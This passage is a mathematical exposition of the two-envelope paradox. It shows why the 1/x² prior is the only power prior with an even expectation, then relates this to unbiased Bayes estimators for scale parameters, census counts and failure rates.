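This ratio is 3/2 for the uniform prior (s = 0), 5/4 for the 1/x prior (s = 1) and 1 for the 1/x² prior (s = 2). It falls as s rises, so 1/x² is the only power prior with an even expectation. If you find $100, the 1/x² prior gives the other envelope a 1/3 chance of holding $200 and a 2/3 chance of holding $50, an average of $100.

Priors that aren't powers of x can also give an even expectation. The expectation is even at y whenever f(y) is a quarter of f(y/2), so you can choose any density between 1 and 2, stretch it over 2 to 4 at a quarter of the height, and continue in both directions. These alternatives no longer work if the expectation must also be even when one check is for three times the other, or ten times.

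### Why 1/x² works for every ratio

Suppose the checks are for x and rx. Switching then gains or loses (r − 1)x, so the amount at stake is proportional to x.

Suppose r is 2 and your check is for between $100 and $101. The gains come from games where x lies between $100 and $101, and the losses from games where x lies between $50 and $50.50. The money at stake is proportional to x, so gains and losses balance if x times its density f(x) has the same integral over both intervals. If r is 10, the second interval runs from $10 to $10.10.

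Gains and losses therefore balance at every amount and for every ratio only if x f(x) gives equal weight to any two intervals that differ only in scale. This requires x f(x) to be proportional to 1/x, so f(x) must be proportional to 1/x². Under this prior, every interval from one power of ten to the next contributes the same amount to the expected money, whereas the 1/x prior gives these intervals equal probability.

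The expected value is y even if you don't know the ratio r, provided that whoever fills the envelopes chooses r independently of x. Each possible ratio gives an expected value of y, so their average is also y. Under the 1/x prior, the expected value is instead the average of ry and y/r, which is 5y/4 when r is 2 and about 5y when r is 10.

### What stays even under 1/x

The 1/x prior makes doubling and halving equally likely, so the expected logarithm of z is the logarithm of y. A player who values money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, would be as pleased by a doubling as upset by a halving, so she would be indifferent to switching at every amount inside the cut-offs. The 1/x prior therefore favours neither envelope when amounts are measured by their logarithms, but it does favour one when they are measured in dollars.

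The same reasoning works for any power x^p. The difference between the two envelopes is then proportional to x^p, so x^p f(x) has to be proportional to 1/x, which gives

f(x) = x^-(1+p).

For the logarithm, the difference is ln r for every x, so f itself must be proportional to 1/x. This is the case p = 0, because (x^p − 1)/p approaches ln x as p approaches zero.

| Prior on x | Chance that you hold the smaller | Expected z | Quantity with an even expectation |
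|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 67% | 1.5y | 1/x |
| 1/√x | 59% | 1.38y | 1/√x |
| 1/x | 50% | 1.25y | log x |
| x^(−3/2) | 41% | 1.12y | √x |
| 1/x² | 33% | y | x |
| 1/x³ | 20% | 0.8y | x² |

The first row is easier to picture with speeds than with money. Suppose one of two cars is twice as fast as the other, and you pick one at random and find that it does 100 km/h. Under a uniform prior on the slower speed, the other car does 200 km/h with probability 2/3 and 50 km/h with probability 1/3. Its expected speed is 150 km/h, but its expected time over 100 km is ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 2 = 1 hour, the same as yours.

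### What could justify 1/x²?

Vázquez found the 1/x² prior by inspecting his switching formula and wrote that he could think of no physical argument for it. The prior is uniform in 1/x, so it would suit someone with a reason to spread their belief evenly over 1/x. Such a reason may exist for a wavelength, whose reciprocal is proportional to frequency, but one is hard to find for the amount on a check.

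The prior 1/x² represents a fairly strong belief that x is near its minimum. If the smallest possible amount is $1, the prior is proper even without an upper cut-off. It gives a probability of 50% to amounts between $1 and $2, 90% to amounts below $10 and 99% to amounts below $100. A player who had no idea of the scale would hardly be so confident that x was small.

Some real quantities have roughly this distribution, such as the populations of large cities in many countries (a pattern known as Zipf's law). Someone who knew that x came from such a source would have good reason to use 1/x², but the prior would then reflect knowledge of the source rather than ignorance.

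The 1/x² prior does have one advantage over 1/x, which is that amounts above the upper cut-off make up a shrinking share of the expected value of y as the cut-offs move apart. With cut-offs of $1 and $100, always switching gains an average of $0.35 per game from amounts below $2, loses $0.35 from amounts above $100, and breaks even in between. The amounts above $100 make up 10% of the expected value of y. That share falls to 1.7% if the upper cut-off is a trillion dollars, whereas under the 1/x prior it stays at a third. Vázquez is therefore right that you can take the limit under 1/x² and keep both the even expectation and the symmetry between the envelopes.

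### No proper prior is even at every amount

For a fixed ratio of two, this follows from the random pick. If the expectation is even at every amount, your chance of holding the smaller check is always 1/3, so its average is also 1/3. But a random pick makes the average 1/2. When 1/x² has a lower cut-off of $1, the amounts between $1 and $2 raise the average to 1/2. You find one of these amounts in a quarter of games, and then you certainly hold the smaller check. In the other three quarters the chance is 1/3, so the overall chance is ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½.

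Another proof covers any game in which you pick at random between two unequal positive amounts, whether or not their ratio is fixed. It uses a function g, such as g(t) = t/(1 + t), that increases, never exceeds a fixed limit and is strictly concave, meaning its graph always bends downwards. For any such function, the average of g over an uncertain amount is less than g of the average amount. For example, if y is $1 and z is $2 with probability 1/3 or $0.50 with probability 2/3, then z averages $1, but g(z) averages 4/9, less than g(1) = 1/2.

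1. Suppose the expected value of z is y at every y. Since z never equals y, it must be uncertain, so the average of g(z) given y is less than g(y).
2. This holds at every y, so the overall average of g(z) is less than the overall average of g(y).
3. A random pick gives y and z the same distribution, so the two overall averages must be equal. Both are finite because g is bounded, even if the amounts themselves have infinite means.

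Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no proper prior can be even at every amount. The proof also works if the expected value of z is below y at some or all amounts, because g increases with the amount. Every proper prior must therefore make switching favourable at some amounts, and Broome's prior makes it favourable at every amount.

The full 1/x² prior avoids the contradiction because it has so much weight near zero that the overall averages of g(y) and g(z) are both infinite.

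Samet, Samet and Schmeidler, in *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles*, rule out a different kind of evenness, in which your chance of holding the smaller check is 1/2 whatever amount you see. Picking a check at random doesn't rule this out by itself, because it only makes the chance 1/2 on average. Their proof takes any number a. If your amount reveals nothing about which check is larger, then learning that yours is larger doesn't change the probability that it is at least a. Nor does it change that probability for the other check. The two probabilities are equal by symmetry, so they remain equal once you learn that yours is larger. But whenever the smaller check is at least a, the larger one is too, so the probabilities can be equal only if a has probability zero of falling between the two amounts. This would have to hold for every a, which is impossible because some fraction lies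 between any two unequal numbers.

Samet and colleagues prove the result without assuming symmetry, and for any number of random quantities. Gill notes that adding symmetry to their result gives his own theorem on independence. When the ratio is fixed, their result implies that no proper prior keeps the expected logarithm even at every amount. The argument with g can't prove this, because logarithms range over all real numbers and no strictly concave function is bounded there.

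### From envelopes to measurements

An even expectation is closely related to an unbiased estimator, whose average over repeated samples equals the true value, whatever that value is. The two envelopes hold 3x in total, so z = 3x − y. Over many games with the same x, y averages 1.5x, so 2y/3 is an unbiased estimator of x. If the posterior mean of x is 2y/3, the expected value of z is 2y − y = y. The 1/x prior instead gives a posterior mean of 3y/4, which averages 12.5% more than x over those games.

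The same thing happens with measurements. Suppose you observe y = θU, where θ is an unknown scale parameter and U is a positive random quantity with a known distribution. In the envelope game, U is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If h is the density of U, the likelihood of θ is h(y/θ)/θ. Multiplying by the prior θ^-s and changing the variable from θ to u = y/θ gives

posterior mean of θ = y × E[U^(s−2)] / E[U^(s−1)].

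Under the 1/θ prior, the posterior mean of θ is y × E[1/U]. Under 1/θ², it is y/E[U], which is unbiased because the mean of y is θ × E[U]. E[1/U] is greater than 1/E[U] unless U is constant, so the posterior mean under 1/θ is too high on average.

Suppose five components have exponentially distributed lifetimes that total 50 hours, and you want to estimate their mean life. U is then the total of five lifetimes, each with mean 1, so E[U] is 5 and E[1/U] is 1/4. The 1/θ prior gives a posterior mean of 12.5 hours, and the 1/θ² prior gives 10 hours, which is the average of the five observed lifetimes. Over repeated samples of five, the estimate from the 1/θ prior averages 25% more than the true mean life. With a hundred components, the excess is only about 1%.

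Meng and Zaslavsky (2002), in *Single Observation Unbiased Priors*, show that 1/θ² is the only power prior 1/θ^s that makes the posterior mean of a scale parameter unbiased. The posterior mean is unbiased only if E[U^(s−1)] equals E[U] × E[U^(s−2)], so U and U^(s−2) must be uncorrelated. But U^(s−2) rises with U when s is above 2 and falls when s is below 2, so s must be 2.

This result requires that θ could be any positive number. If θ has a known minimum above zero, y/E[U] will sometimes fall below it, which a posterior mean cannot do. Meng and Zaslavsky conclude that no prior gives an unbiased posterior mean in that case. If θ and the data must both be powers of a fixed number, such as two, the weights that give an unbiased posterior mean are proportional to 1/θ. Similarly, masses proportional to 1/x gave the even expectation when x had to be a power of two.

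### Unbiased for which quantity?

An engineer may instead describe the same components by their failure rate, λ = 1/τ, where τ is the mean life. The unbiased estimate of the rate is 4/50, or 0.08 failures per hour. This is not the reciprocal of 10 hours, because averaging reciprocals differs from taking the reciprocal of an average.

| Prior on the mean life τ | Same prior, for the rate λ | Posterior mean of τ (hours) | Posterior mean of λ (per hour) |
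|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1/λ² | 16.7 | 0.08 |
| 1/τ | 1/λ | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| 1/τ² | uniform | 10 | 0.12 |
| unbiased estimates | | 10 | 0.08 |

No prior in the table gives unbiased estimates of both the mean life and the failure rate. The prior that is unbiased for the mean life gives a rate 50% too high, and the one that is unbiased for the rate gives a mean life 67% too high. The 1/x prior makes both estimates 25% too high, much as the two envelope players each expect the other to have more.

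The conflict disappears with logarithms. Under the 1/x prior, the posterior mean of log τ is unbiased, and so is that of log λ, because log λ = −log τ. Converting them back gives 11.1 hours and 0.090 failures per hour, which are reciprocals of each other. In general, the prior θ^-(1+p) makes the posterior mean of θ^p unbiased, the same rule as for the envelopes.

Hartigan (1965), in *The Asymptotically Unbiased Prior Distribution*, found which prior minimises the bias of an estimate for large samples. With squared error, this prior is the Fisher information. Jeffreys's general rule uses the square root of the Fisher information, which stays consistent when you relabel a parameter. Hartigan's squared-error rule lacks this consistency, so applying it to τ and then to λ gives two contradictory priors. His formula also allows other measures of error, and using the squared difference between logarithms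 gives 1/θ for a scale parameter.

*Priors for second-order unbiased Bayes estimators* (Sakai, Matsuda and Kubokawa, 2024) describes a trade-off between unbiased estimates and accurate intervals. The trade-off is large for the engineer's five readings of a length, whose squared deviations added up to 0.26. The 1/σ prior gives accurate 95% intervals for the length, but its posterior mean for the variance σ² is 0.13, twice the unbiased estimate of 0.065. A 1/σ³ prior gives 0.065, but its 95% intervals for the length would contain the true value only about 88% of the time. The engineer would need a 1/σ² prior to make the estimate of σ itself unbiased.

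An unbiased prior may not exist. Sakai and colleagues show that no single prior removes the leading part of the bias at every sample size for a gamma distribution whose shape and scale are both unknown. They do construct such a prior for data that fall into groups. In simulations with few groups, it gave less biased estimates of the variance between groups than two alternatives did, but a version of Jeffreys's prior was sometimes better for the variance within groups.

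### Counts, where 1/x is unbiased

For counts, the 1/x prior can give an unbiased posterior mean. Meng and Zaslavsky began with a problem from the United States census, which misses some households. Suppose a block contains N households and the census counts each one independently with probability p. If it counts y households, the unbiased estimator of N is y/p, and 1/N is the only prior whose posterior mean equals y/p.

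If p is 0.9 and the census counts 18 households, the posterior mean is 20 under the prior 1/N and 20.11 under a uniform prior on N. The extra 0.11 is trivial for one block, but the uniform prior adds it to every block, including those with no counted households. Over 10,000 blocks, it adds about 1,100 households. This is a persuasive reason to want unbiasedness, because the census needs accurate totals. Block boundaries are also largely arbitrary, so Meng and Zaslavsky want the estimated total to be the same whether the blocks are estimated separately and added or merged first. They show that, under mild conditions, only an unbiased prior gives this consistency.

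The exponent in the unbiased prior differs between counts and scale parameters because their errors grow at different rates. The variance of a count is proportional to N, while the variance of θU is proportional to θ². In nearly all of Meng and Zaslavsky's standard examples, the unbiased prior is one divided by the variance. Scale parameters restricted to powers of a fixed number are an exception. Meng and Zaslavsky could not find a general explanation for the pattern.

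Unbiasedness therefore depends on how you collect the data. Suppose a machine breaks down five times in 50 hours. If you had planned to watch for 50 hours, the unbiased estimate of the rate is 5/50, or 0.10 per hour, which the 1/λ prior gives. If you had planned to stop at the fifth breakdown, the unbiased estimate is 0.08 per hour, which requires the 1/λ² prior. The likelihood is proportional to λ^5 e^(−50λ) in both cases. Lindley objected to Jeffreys's general rule on the grounds that a prior shouldn't depend on the plan of the experiment, and the same objection applies to choosing a prior for unbiasedness.

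### Why a proper prior gives a biased posterior mean

The priors that made these estimates unbiased were all improper, for much the same reason that no proper prior gives an even expectation at every amount. Let t be the posterior mean of θ, and suppose that it is also unbiased. For any given θ, t averages θ, so the overall average of tθ equals that of θ². For any given data, θ averages t, so the overall average of tθ also equals that of t². The average squared error is then

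E[(t − θ)²] = E[t²] − 2E[tθ] + E[θ²] = 0.

The estimate would have to be exactly right every time. Bickel and Blackwell's *A Note on Bayes Estimates* extends this result to some other ways of measuring error.

That proof requires the squares to have finite averages. *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* (Consonni and Veronese, 1993) restates a stronger theorem that Bickel and Mallows proved in 1988. If two random quantities are non-negative or have finite means, and the expected value of each given the other equals that other, then the two must be equal. For positive quantities, the function g gives a quick proof. Given the data, θ averages t, so the average of g(θ) can't exceed that of g(t). Given θ, t averages θ, so the average of g(t) can't exceed that of g(θ). The two averages are therefore equal, which is possible only if no uncertainty remains.

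Bickel and Mallows also gave two examples in which the conclusion fails for improper priors. The priors are the density 1/θ² on the positive numbers and weights of 1/θ on the powers of two, the same ones that give an even expectation in the envelope game.

Consonni and Veronese doubt that these are real exceptions. They consider two quantities to coincide if their difference is almost certain to be smaller than any fixed amount. As a lower cut-off on the 1/θ² prior moves towards zero, nearly all the probability moves with it. With a cut-off of a millionth of a cent, x has only about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding a cent. Both envelopes then almost certainly hold practically nothing, so their contents coincide in this sense.

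This correctly describes the limit, but unbiasedness doesn't cause it. In another of their examples, a 1/θ³ prior also makes the two quantities coincide, although the posterior mean is only half the observation. The limit also doesn't help a player who has found $100, because the other envelope still holds either $50 or $200.
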